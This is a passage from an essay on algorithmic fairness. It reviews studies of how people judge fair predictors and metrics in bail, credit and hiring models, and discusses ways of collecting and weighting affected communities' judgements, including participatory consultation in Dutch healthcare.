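The formal group definitions are symmetrical. A model that approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants violates demographic parity to the same degree as one that does the reverse, but many people do not see the two as equivalent.

The scholarship study shows most clearly that people's fairness judgements can depend on which group is affected. Alkhathlan and colleagues labelled the groups by race for half the participants and called them "purple" and "yellow" for the rest. Which group had the higher grades made a significant difference in five of the six versions of the experiment with race labels, but in none of the six with colours. In one version, six students of one race had higher grades than two of the other, and the ranking followed the grades. When the six were Black, 92 per cent of participants rated this as fair, compared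 with 70 per cent when they were white. In another, the ranking moved the two students with the highest grades down to satisfy ARP. This seemed fair to 5 per cent of participants when the two were Black and 18 per cent when they were white.

The last two figures are both low, so participants disliked the re-ranking in either case. But they were consistently more lenient towards rankings that benefited Black students. The bail study has a similar pattern. Among participants who saw a model that did not use race but released more Black than white defendants, 81 per cent rated it mostly or completely fair, compared with 51 per cent when it released more white defendants. With only about 40 people in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

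Neither result shows which participants judged asymmetrically. Alkhathlan and colleagues recorded participants' race but analysed everyone together. The asymmetry may reflect Black participants defending their group or white participants making allowances for past discrimination.

The hiring and bail experiments by Lima and colleagues, in which two-thirds of participants were white, did split the results by race, politics and gender. The racial difference in views of the affirmative bail algorithm, described earlier, rests on roughly 50 participants of colour for each type of algorithm, of whom about 20 were Black. In hiring, liberals trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more than conservatives did. But in both experiments, people rated an algorithm that treated everyone equally above those that favoured any group, and their opinion of it did not differ by politics, race or gender.

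The agreement about equal treatment may not extend to specific mathematical definitions. The description said that the algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people regardless of their group, which is close to individual fairness. Someone who wants equal approval rates and someone who wants equal error rates could both endorse it, and they would discover their disagreement only when the groups differed in qualifications or arrest records. Lima and colleagues note that other notions of fairness might have received less support.

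### What the definitions leave out

Group definitions compare rates between groups but do not limit how high the rates are. In the bail study, 39 per cent of participants rated at least one model as largely unbiased but largely unfair. One of them, shown a model that wrongly denied bail to 35 per cent of defendants of each race, accepted that this was unbiased but thought it "still seems like a high error rate". A lender could similarly satisfy equalised odds while rejecting many creditworthy applicants, as long as its error rates were the same for both groups.

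Mathematical fairness definitions also take the data as given. One participant in the second credit study wanted to give accuracy less weight because the data recorded the judgements of bank staff. He saw little merit in making the model match "tellers who may or may not be implementing those biases". Lima and colleagues describe scholars who object to the whole approach for the same reason. These scholars argue that a model that satisfies a fairness criterion in an unjust society can hide the injustice, and that a better model would correct for it, for instance by lowering the risk scores of over-policed groups. Tong and colleagues found that people do consider where a disparity comes from. But their participants could only guess at the cause from the amount of data, and no amount would reveal biased policing or lending.

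Respect is missing for a more practical reason. In the first credit study, Luo and colleagues explain that this side of fairness is relatively hard to measure because it depends on whether people understand what the system tells them and feel respected. The studies in this section could not measure it either, because their participants were not dealing with an institution.

Recourse means that a person can do something to change the decision. Suppose two lenders refuse the same number of applicants in each group, but one refuses people with low savings and the other refuses people who opened their first bank account late. A person can build up savings but cannot change the date of a first account. The two lenders would score the same on demographic parity, and could score the same on equalised odds. Harrison and colleagues mention researchers who argue that a model is fair only if it offers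 recourse, and who would accept employment status as an input more readily than age at first arrest.

A definition of a fair model also assumes that a model should be used. In eight of the twelve bail conditions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model, by majorities of 58 to 81 per cent. Of those who saw the model that released more Black defendants without using race, 81 per cent considered it fair, but only 44 per cent would have chosen a model over a judge. Most people who preferred a judge said that a judge could consider each case individually. They may still have accepted prediction, because a judge who decides on bail also has to guess whether the defendant will return. The survey did not offer the arrangement that Broward County used, in which a judge sees the score and then decides. Harrison and colleagues warn that surveys which offer only a choice between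 models are unlikely to reveal what people really want.

### Why metrics remain useful

Defenders of formal definitions can reply that people can check and enforce a metric but not an impression. Luo and colleagues give similar reasons for specialists' reliance on group statistics, which are practical to calculate, fit legal requirements and allow comparisons between models. Before launching a model, a lender can find out whether women's approval rate is at least 80 per cent of men's, but not whether people will call the model fair, because that may depend on whether a survey shows them approval rates or mistakes and whether it mentions race.

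Metrics can also reveal harm that people cannot see from their own treatment, such as the unequal error rates that ProPublica found in COMPAS. These are good reasons to have metrics, but they do not help a regulator choose between them. Demographic parity and equalised odds are equally easy to calculate, and enforcing one may force lenders to break the other. Ease of checking can even be a drawback if it draws attention away from something more important. The version of counterfactual fairness that participants liked best is simple to test, but a model full of proxies can easily pass it.

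The reply also overstates the contrast between metrics and impressions. The 18 people in the second credit study began with impressions and ended with 47 criteria that a computer could check, though researchers had to write code for some of the criteria during the sessions. The teenager's rule about weights is as definite as equalised odds, but it would be harder to apply to a complex model. Such a model has no single weight for each feature, so an auditor would have to estimate how much each feature contributes.

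Parts of recourse and respect can be checked in the same way. An auditor can test whether each refused applicant could have got the loan by changing something within their control. A regulator can require the lender to give a reason for every refusal and can count how many appeals it answers within a month, though it cannot order the lender to make people feel respected.

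## Collecting, combining and weighing fairness judgements

The 18 people in the second credit study wrote 47 criteria, and a lender could hardly apply all of them to one model. To turn such judgements into a design decision, a developer has to choose whom to ask and how, settle conflicts between the answers, and decide whether some people's answers should count for more.

### How the question is presented

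Specialists often inspect a predictor by plotting it, and a developer might show the public the same plot. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) tested whether the presentation format changes how fair people judge a predictor to be. They recruited 80 US participants through Prolific, four of them African-American, and excluded five who got both comprehension questions wrong.

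Participants judged predictors for two models, one of reoffending and one of loan repayment. Some saw each predictor as a scatterplot and others read a text summary of the same data. They voted on whether the model should include the predictor and rated its fairness from 0 to 100.

Overall, people were less willing to include a predictor when they saw a scatterplot than when they saw a text summary, but the effect depended on the predictor. The figures below, which come from the published regression coefficients, show how much the text summary multiplied the odds of a vote to include, compared with the scatterplot.

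| Predictor | Loan model | Reoffending model |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Loan amount or prior convictions | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Weight or height (invented data) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Text had the opposite effect for age in the loan model, making people less willing to include it. This may not hold for real ages, because the loan data contained none and the researchers made them up by rescaling applicants' incomes.

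van Berkel and colleagues suspect that scatterplots made differences between groups easier to see. But some participants could not read the plots, and one called them "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". A confused person may vote against a predictor out of caution, which a developer could mistake for a moral objection.

Women rated the predictors' fairness at 52.9 on average and men at 65.3. The test of this gap seems to have treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the gap look more certain than it is. In the larger 2022 bail survey, men's and women's average ratings barely differed. The two studies used different predictors, so women may object more to some predictors without being stricter in general.

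### Who gets asked

van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, examined whom researchers recruit. They reviewed 200 papers, published up to 2022, from two computer science conferences: CHI, on human-computer interaction, and FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency. The papers contained 283 studies.

Only 12.4 per cent of the studies, about 35, reported participants' race. For the rest, readers cannot tell whether any minoritised ethnic group took part. More studies reported gender (64 per cent) and age (half). At FAccT, the conference devoted to fairness, 39 per cent of studies reported gender, compared with 69 per cent at CHI.

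For 180 studies, the reviewers could work out where participants lived. In 97 of these, all participants lived in the United States. Two studies had participants from South America and none had any from Africa. Researchers mostly recruited in the first author's country, so the pattern largely reflects where the authors work.

Reporting race more often would not be enough, because the median study had only 34 participants. A US sample of 34 people that matched the population would include four or five Black people. The review also does not show how many studies asked decision subjects, because its category of "domain experts/stakeholders" (82 studies) includes both health workers and other people with a close personal involvement.

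Some researchers have since planned their samples around race. Lima and colleagues, for example, designed their 2025 hiring experiment so that about half the participants would be white.

### Voting, discussing and voting again

People answer surveys alone and may never hear an argument that would change their minds. In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) let people discuss predictors between votes. Their 90 US participants from Mechanical Turk included 70 white and 12 Black people. Thirty worked alone, 30 in groups of three with a randomly chosen leader, and 30 in groups of three without a leader.

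An automated chat program led each session. It showed a graph of how reoffending in ProPublica's data varied with one predictor, and asked everyone to vote privately on whether a model should use that predictor. Participants then explained their votes. If the votes were split, the group voted again. Each group did this for 11 predictors, two of which (height and dominant hand) the researchers had invented to check that people were paying attention.

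Most participants voted to include prior charges (93.3 per cent) and age (86.7 per cent), and only 13.3 per cent voted to include dominant hand. The vote on race was closer. A majority of all participants voted to exclude it, as did majorities in both kinds of group, but there was no majority for excluding it among people working alone. With 30 voters in each condition, this difference could be due to chance. Some people voted to include race because of the chart they were shown. One wrote, "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie." The chart showed recorded reoffending, which depends partly on whom the police arrest.

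Participants' own race had no significant effect on their votes about race (p = 0.522). This is weak evidence that Black and white people agree, because with 12 Black voters the study could reliably have detected only a gap of more than about 40 percentage points.

Discussion sometimes brought in facts that the graph left out. One participant pointed out that drink-driving is a felony in some states and a misdemeanour in others, so the degree of a charge may say more about the state than the person. The other two members of the group agreed. But most disagreements survived discussion. Every split in a group of three was two against one, and there were 74 of them:

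| What happened after discussion | Splits |
|---|---|
| The two persuaded the one | 25 |
| The one persuaded the two | 5 |
| The majority changed, but the group stayed split | 9 |
| The majority stayed the same and the group stayed split | 35 |

A lone dissenter was five times as likely to give in as to win over both of the others. In groups with a leader, women changed their votes in 39.6 per cent of revotes and men in 18.6 per cent. This difference was only just significant and did not appear in groups without a leader. Even so, if each discussion group includes only one minoritised person, that person may give in to the others.

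van Berkel and colleagues also measured how much the members of each group differed in age, gender, race and income. More diverse groups agreed more with the majority of the whole study, especially after discussion. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with the majority does not make a group right. A mixed group also resembles the whole sample more closely than a uniform one does, so some extra agreement is to be expected. And a group that shared a relevant experience and voted differently because of it would have scored badly on this measure.

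### Process fairness

A model uses several predictors at once, so a developer needs some way to combine the votes on each. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, proposed assessing the process by which a model decides as well as its outcomes. In the definition that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues published in 2018, process fairness is the share of people who accept every predictor in the model:

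process fairness = people who accept all the predictors ÷ people asked

Suppose a model has three predictors and 80 of 100 people accept each one. If the same 20 people reject all three, process fairness, the share of people who accept every predictor, is 80 per cent. If a different 20 people reject each predictor, it is 40 per cent. The developer therefore needs each person's answers on all three predictors, not just the totals for each one. Adding a predictor cannot raise the score, and a model with no predictors would score 100 per cent, so the developer has to balance process fairness against accuracy.

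*Algorithmic Fairness* describes three versions of the measure, one for each question in the 2018 companion study: whether a predictor is fair in itself, whether it is fair if it improves accuracy, and whether it is fair if it increases a disparity. Answers to the last question may depend on its wording. Respondents to a survey form from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems judge whether a predictor is fair if it makes Black people more likely than white people to be assessed as higher risk. The form does not specify whether those assessments are wrong, so respondents who assume they are correct are answering a different question from those who assume they are mistaken.

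*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* objects that process fairness ignores how the model uses its inputs, and that a decision process is not unfair just because it uses a sensitive predictor. Northpointe's separate test for women supports the objection, since using the defendant's sex might have corrected a bias in the scores.

*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) criticises the measure as open to human subjectivity, and *Algorithmic Fairness* warns that it can introduce the raters' own prejudices. The first paper describes an alternative that needs no raters and instead compares how a model reaches its decisions about similar people in two groups. A score near 1 means that the model treats their information alike. But a model that counted friends' arrests against everyone in the same way could score well, even if nearly everybody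 thought it wrong to use that information. The two measures detect different problems, so a developer could reasonably use both.

### How weighting changes the result

Process fairness counts every rater's judgement equally, so a small group has little influence on the score. If 20 of 100 raters belong to a minoritised group and all 20 reject a predictor, it can still score 80 per cent.

Take an invented survey of 80 people from the majority and 20 from a minoritised group. They vote on whether a bail model may use the defendant's neighbourhood. In the majority, 70 per cent accept it (56 people), and in the minoritised group 20 per cent do (4 people). With one person, one vote, the result is

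(56 + 4) ÷ 100 = 60 per cent

and the model includes neighbourhood. If each group counts equally, it is

(70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 45 per cent

and the model excludes it. Nobody has changed their mind. In general, if the minoritised group has a share w of the total weight, support is

70 − 50 × w per cent

which falls below half once w exceeds 0.4.

Giving each person one vote treats the question as a matter for the whole public. Giving each group equal weight prevents a large group from outvoting a small one on every predictor, but it gives each minoritised rater four times the vote of a majority rater. Groups could also be weighted by how many of their members the model will score. Black defendants made up 51 per cent of ProPublica's main sample. If the minoritised raters were Black and the model scored a similar mix of defendants, support for using neighbourhood would be about 44 per cent, and it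 would again be excluded.

Equal weighting also increases sampling error. If these 100 people are a sample of the public, the margin of error on the 45 per cent is about 10 points either way, mostly because only 20 of them are minoritised. A new survey could easily put support above half. Recruiting more minoritised people would reduce this error, whichever weights the developer used.

Somebody must also decide which groups to count. Dividing the same 100 raters by sex, disability or experience of arrest could give another result. A developer who has already seen the votes can often choose groups that give the result they want.

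### Negotiating a metric

Groups can also try to agree instead of voting. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, designed a procedure for agreeing on a fairness metric, and tested it with 18 people without AI expertise and a model of credit ratings. The name stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate:

- **Explain:** in an individual session, each person uses interactive software to learn what eight metrics mean, down to which applicants each metric counts as unfairly treated.
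- **Ask:** the person ranks three metrics, sets limits on unfairness and gives reasons.
- **Review:** a team goes through the definitions together.
- **Negotiate:** the team looks for a metric, or a combination, that every member accepts.

Each session lasted an hour. The researchers put people with different preferences in the same team and did not intervene in the negotiations.

The most common first choice, made by seven people, was conditional statistical parity. It requires equal approval rates for people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as job or savings:

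P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = b)

where L is the relevant feature. One participant saw a weakness in this. Age affects people's credit history and employment, so comparing only people with the same credit history may hide a disadvantage for the young.

The three teams negotiated in different ways. Team 1 followed the majority and dropped the least popular metrics at the start. Two of its six members lost their first choice before the team discussed anyone's reasons in depth. The team then split three against three over the remaining two metrics. In Team 2, everyone explained their preferences and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. Team 3 held a debate, which two speakers dominated.

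All three teams ended with a compromise that combined conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, the favourite metric in the first credit study. Team 2 added consistency, which requires similar applicants to get the same prediction. Teams 1 and 2 prioritised conditional statistical parity, while Team 3 prioritised counterfactual fairness.

Combining the same preferences differently would have changed the outcome. Luo and colleagues scored each person's first, second and third choices with 3, 2 and 1 points. Conditional statistical parity got 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Consistency would have come second under this scoring, but two of the three teams left it out.

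A compromise can also postpone the conflict. One member of Team 1 suggested using counterfactual fairness only when somebody complained, which would help only applicants who knew something was wrong and had time to object. People who agree on a metric may also still disagree about how strictly to apply it. In the individual sessions, participants had set limits on differences between groups that ranged from 0 to 30 per cent.

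The participants had varied ethnicities and nationalities, but the researchers formed the teams by metric preference and did not analyse whether minoritised members conceded more often. The task also assumed that the lender would use a model.

### Starting before there is a model

*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) proposes consulting minoritised people before anyone defines what an AI system is for. It sets conditions for the consultation instead of a fixed procedure. For example, participants must be able to refuse AI altogether and must keep control over the research process and its results.

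The researchers applied these conditions to Dutch healthcare with 13 women and non-binary people of colour, split into groups of eight and five. Each group met weekly for four sessions of three to four hours in a neighbourhood community centre. The researchers provided food and made sure the payments would not reduce participants' welfare benefits. A woman of colour who relied on healthcare services herself led the sessions.

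In the first session, the leader asked each person to describe the healthcare experiences that had mattered to them, and did not mention AI. One mother had taken her child to a family doctor, but left after he or she greeted them with a remark about the bulging belly buttons of "dark children in Africa". Another had gone to a practice without an appointment because her child would not stop crying, and the doctor told her she could not just turn up. A different doctor sent the child to hospital, where the child stayed for two weeks with a lung virus.

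The second session turned these experiences into rules for healthcare. Participants wanted doctors to listen and take them seriously instead of "always prescribing painkillers". They could reword or reject any proposed rule. All of them asked for copies, and some wanted to submit the rules as a petition.

AI came up only in the third session. Participants drew their experiences, then discussed whether, where and how AI should have a role in responding to them. They found this difficult at first, and one said, "It is hard to think about something I do not have knowledge about." The leader then described a real tool, still in development, for predicting the risk of cardiovascular disease.

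Participants kept returning to their own experience, including a recent leak of cervical cancer screening data. One doubted that AI would make her comfortable when her doctor did not. Here distrust of doctors seems to have spread to AI, though the job interview experiments showed no such effect. The group did not decide for or against AI, but insisted that research into patients' experiences should come before any design and that patients should be involved throughout.

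Five municipal policy workers joined the fourth session, three in one group and two in the other. The session was meant to produce guidelines for AI policy but produced none. Participants wanted to talk instead about how the health system was failing them. They asked the policy workers questions, recorded the answers and requested contact details. Some policy workers were frustrated that participants knew little about AI.

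*AI From the Margins (AIM)* counts this as a result because it exposed the gap between the policy workers' view of AI and the participants'. That is a reasonable observation about the meeting, but if the sessions succeed whether or not they produce guidelines, it is hard to know what would count as failure. The researchers present the sessions as an illustration of their approach, not a test of it. A developer would leave with rules about how doctors should treat patients, which matter for deciding whether to build a tool, but with little guidance on which predictors the tool should use.

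### The argument for giving lived experience more weight

The approach draws on standpoint theory, which holds that people at the margins of an institution can see how it uses power in ways that people at its centre miss. Not everyone who values lived experience accepts this. According to *AI From the Margins (AIM)*, a rival framework treats minoritised people's experience as one perspective among many that can improve a design. The argument for giving it more weight can be set out in steps:

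1. Whether a predictor is fair depends partly on how an institution produces its records and what it does with the scores.
2. People whom the institution scores or investigates see parts of this that designers do not.
3. The designers' data do not reveal what those people see.
4. Designers should therefore ask these people, and give their judgements more weight than those of people without the experience.

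The claim about records is well supported. For example, the number of past child welfare cases depends on who reports a family and how well the agency helps it. There is also good evidence that people see things the data omit, such as the pressure Kassy was under when she signed her medical release.

The final step is weaker because it recommends that designers ask people and also give them extra votes, and the premises support only the asking. Ruth, the invented rater from an earlier section, learned at her brother's hearing that prosecutors sometimes cite juvenile charges that a judge has dismissed. Once she tells Dana, Dana knows it too and can change her own vote.

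Defenders of extra weight can answer that people can't always share such knowledge so easily. Ruth may be unable to explain it on a seven-point scale, or Dana may not believe her. The chatroom experiment gives this worry some support, since lone dissenters seldom persuaded the other two. Extra votes would compensate for listeners who discount what they hear, but a better discussion might also do this.

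Another argument for extra votes is that people who bear the consequences of a decision arguably deserve more say in it, even if they know no more than anyone else. A wrong prediction can keep a defendant in jail, while most survey respondents lose nothing by it. This is a moral claim about risk, which no survey could prove. It also implies weighting people by their exposure to the model, which would give a white defendant such as Vernon Prater more weight than a Black accountant who will never have a bail hearing.

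### Disagreement within groups

Minoritised people disagree with one another. In the invented vote, four of the 20 minoritised raters accepted neighbourhood as a predictor, and in one child welfare workshop, people who all wanted to abolish the existing system disagreed about its predictive tools. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* acknowledges this, citing the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's concept of intersectionality, the idea that race, class, gender and other systems of power combine to shape experience. For instance, a Black queer patient's view cannot be inferred from the views of Black patients or queer patients in general.

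Disagreement only slightly weakens the case for asking people what they think is fair, because one person can reveal a fact that everyone else has missed. If two mothers disagree about whether past cases are a fair predictor, a developer can ask what each has seen and check it. Disagreement is a bigger problem for voting by group. Equal weighting reduces 20 people's different opinions to a single figure of 20 per cent, and gives a person with no relevant experience the same vote as someone who has spent a month in jail awaiting trial.

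Weighting by experience would avoid this, but it means asking people whether they have been arrested or investigated, the kind of intrusive question that the 2022 bail survey left out.

### Approval of biased systems

Minoritised people's approval of a system should not override an audit that finds a gap in how often it is wrong about each group. This follows from the knowledge argument, because people know how an institution has treated them but not its model's error rate for each group. Without this limit, a company might argue that lived experience carries authority, so minoritised people's approval makes a biased system acceptable. The hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues does not support that conclusion, since even the minority participants whose ratings rose after reading about past injustice still found the algorithm unfair on average. But minoritised people might approve of a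 biased system in other settings.

A critic could reply that this counts minoritised people's judgements only when they complain. There is some reason to treat complaints and approval differently, since a complaint may reveal a harm that an audit missed, whereas approval cannot show that no harm exists. Still, approval should count for something when the question is about values. The agency head who proposed using zip codes to bring jobs to struggling areas understood the risks of that predictor, and a rule banning it whenever anyone objected would have given her judgement no weight.

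Outcome favourability may also influence affected people's judgements. But lenders and courts have interests too, and they usually design the model.

### The burden on participants

The Dutch sessions took each participant 12 to 16 hours. People in the EARN study spent two hours and received a £20 voucher, and those in the chatroom experiment spent about 24 minutes and received $4. The shorter methods reach more people, but they would have left no time for the stories that led to the Dutch participants' rules.

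Consultation can therefore add to the work that institutions already impose on minoritised people, such as correcting errors in their records, and can require them to describe humiliating experiences to strangers. Fair pay, food and a nearby venue reduce this burden. One participant in *AI From the Margins (AIM)* said that "the people responsible for this do not dare to come here". *AIM* also argues that policymakers should connect people's experiences to policy, instead of expecting participants to learn technical language.

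Developers can also avoid asking people to repeat themselves. Someone designing a child welfare model could start with what parents have already told researchers, and use new sessions for unanswered questions. This would not help with a new kind of system, and if a designer misreads a summary of old interviews, the people interviewed are not there to correct the mistake.

### Consultation without power

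An institution can collect judgements carefully and then ignore them. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* cites research by Delgado and colleagues, who found that participants typically join a project after others have defined the problem and the criteria for success. It also cites Corbett and colleagues, who argue that an institution gains power by defining the problem, and that later consultation does not share this power with participants. For example, a lender that asks the public to choose between two metrics has already decided to use a model, and it can then cite the consultation as evidence that the public approves.

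Starting earlier helps but does not remove the problem. The Dutch participants could refuse AI as part of the exercise, but the cardiovascular tool was already in development, and the policy workers were free to disregard what they heard. Some of the most useful outcomes may take time. Participants left with contact details and recordings of the officials' answers, which they could use to hold the municipality to those answers.

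Consultation is easier to defend when the institution publishes people's objections and has to answer them. Weak influence may then be better than none, and a documented objection is plausibly harder to ignore than a private one. Otherwise, people have given up their time and may have made a bad system look legitimate.

An institution can limit its own discretion by committing in advance. In the invented vote, the court could announce before the survey that it will drop neighbourhood from the model if fewer than half of either group accept its use. Since only 20 per cent of the minoritised raters accept it, the court would then have to remove it, whatever the majority thought. To give people a say over whether the model should exist, the court would have to make a similar promise before buying one.
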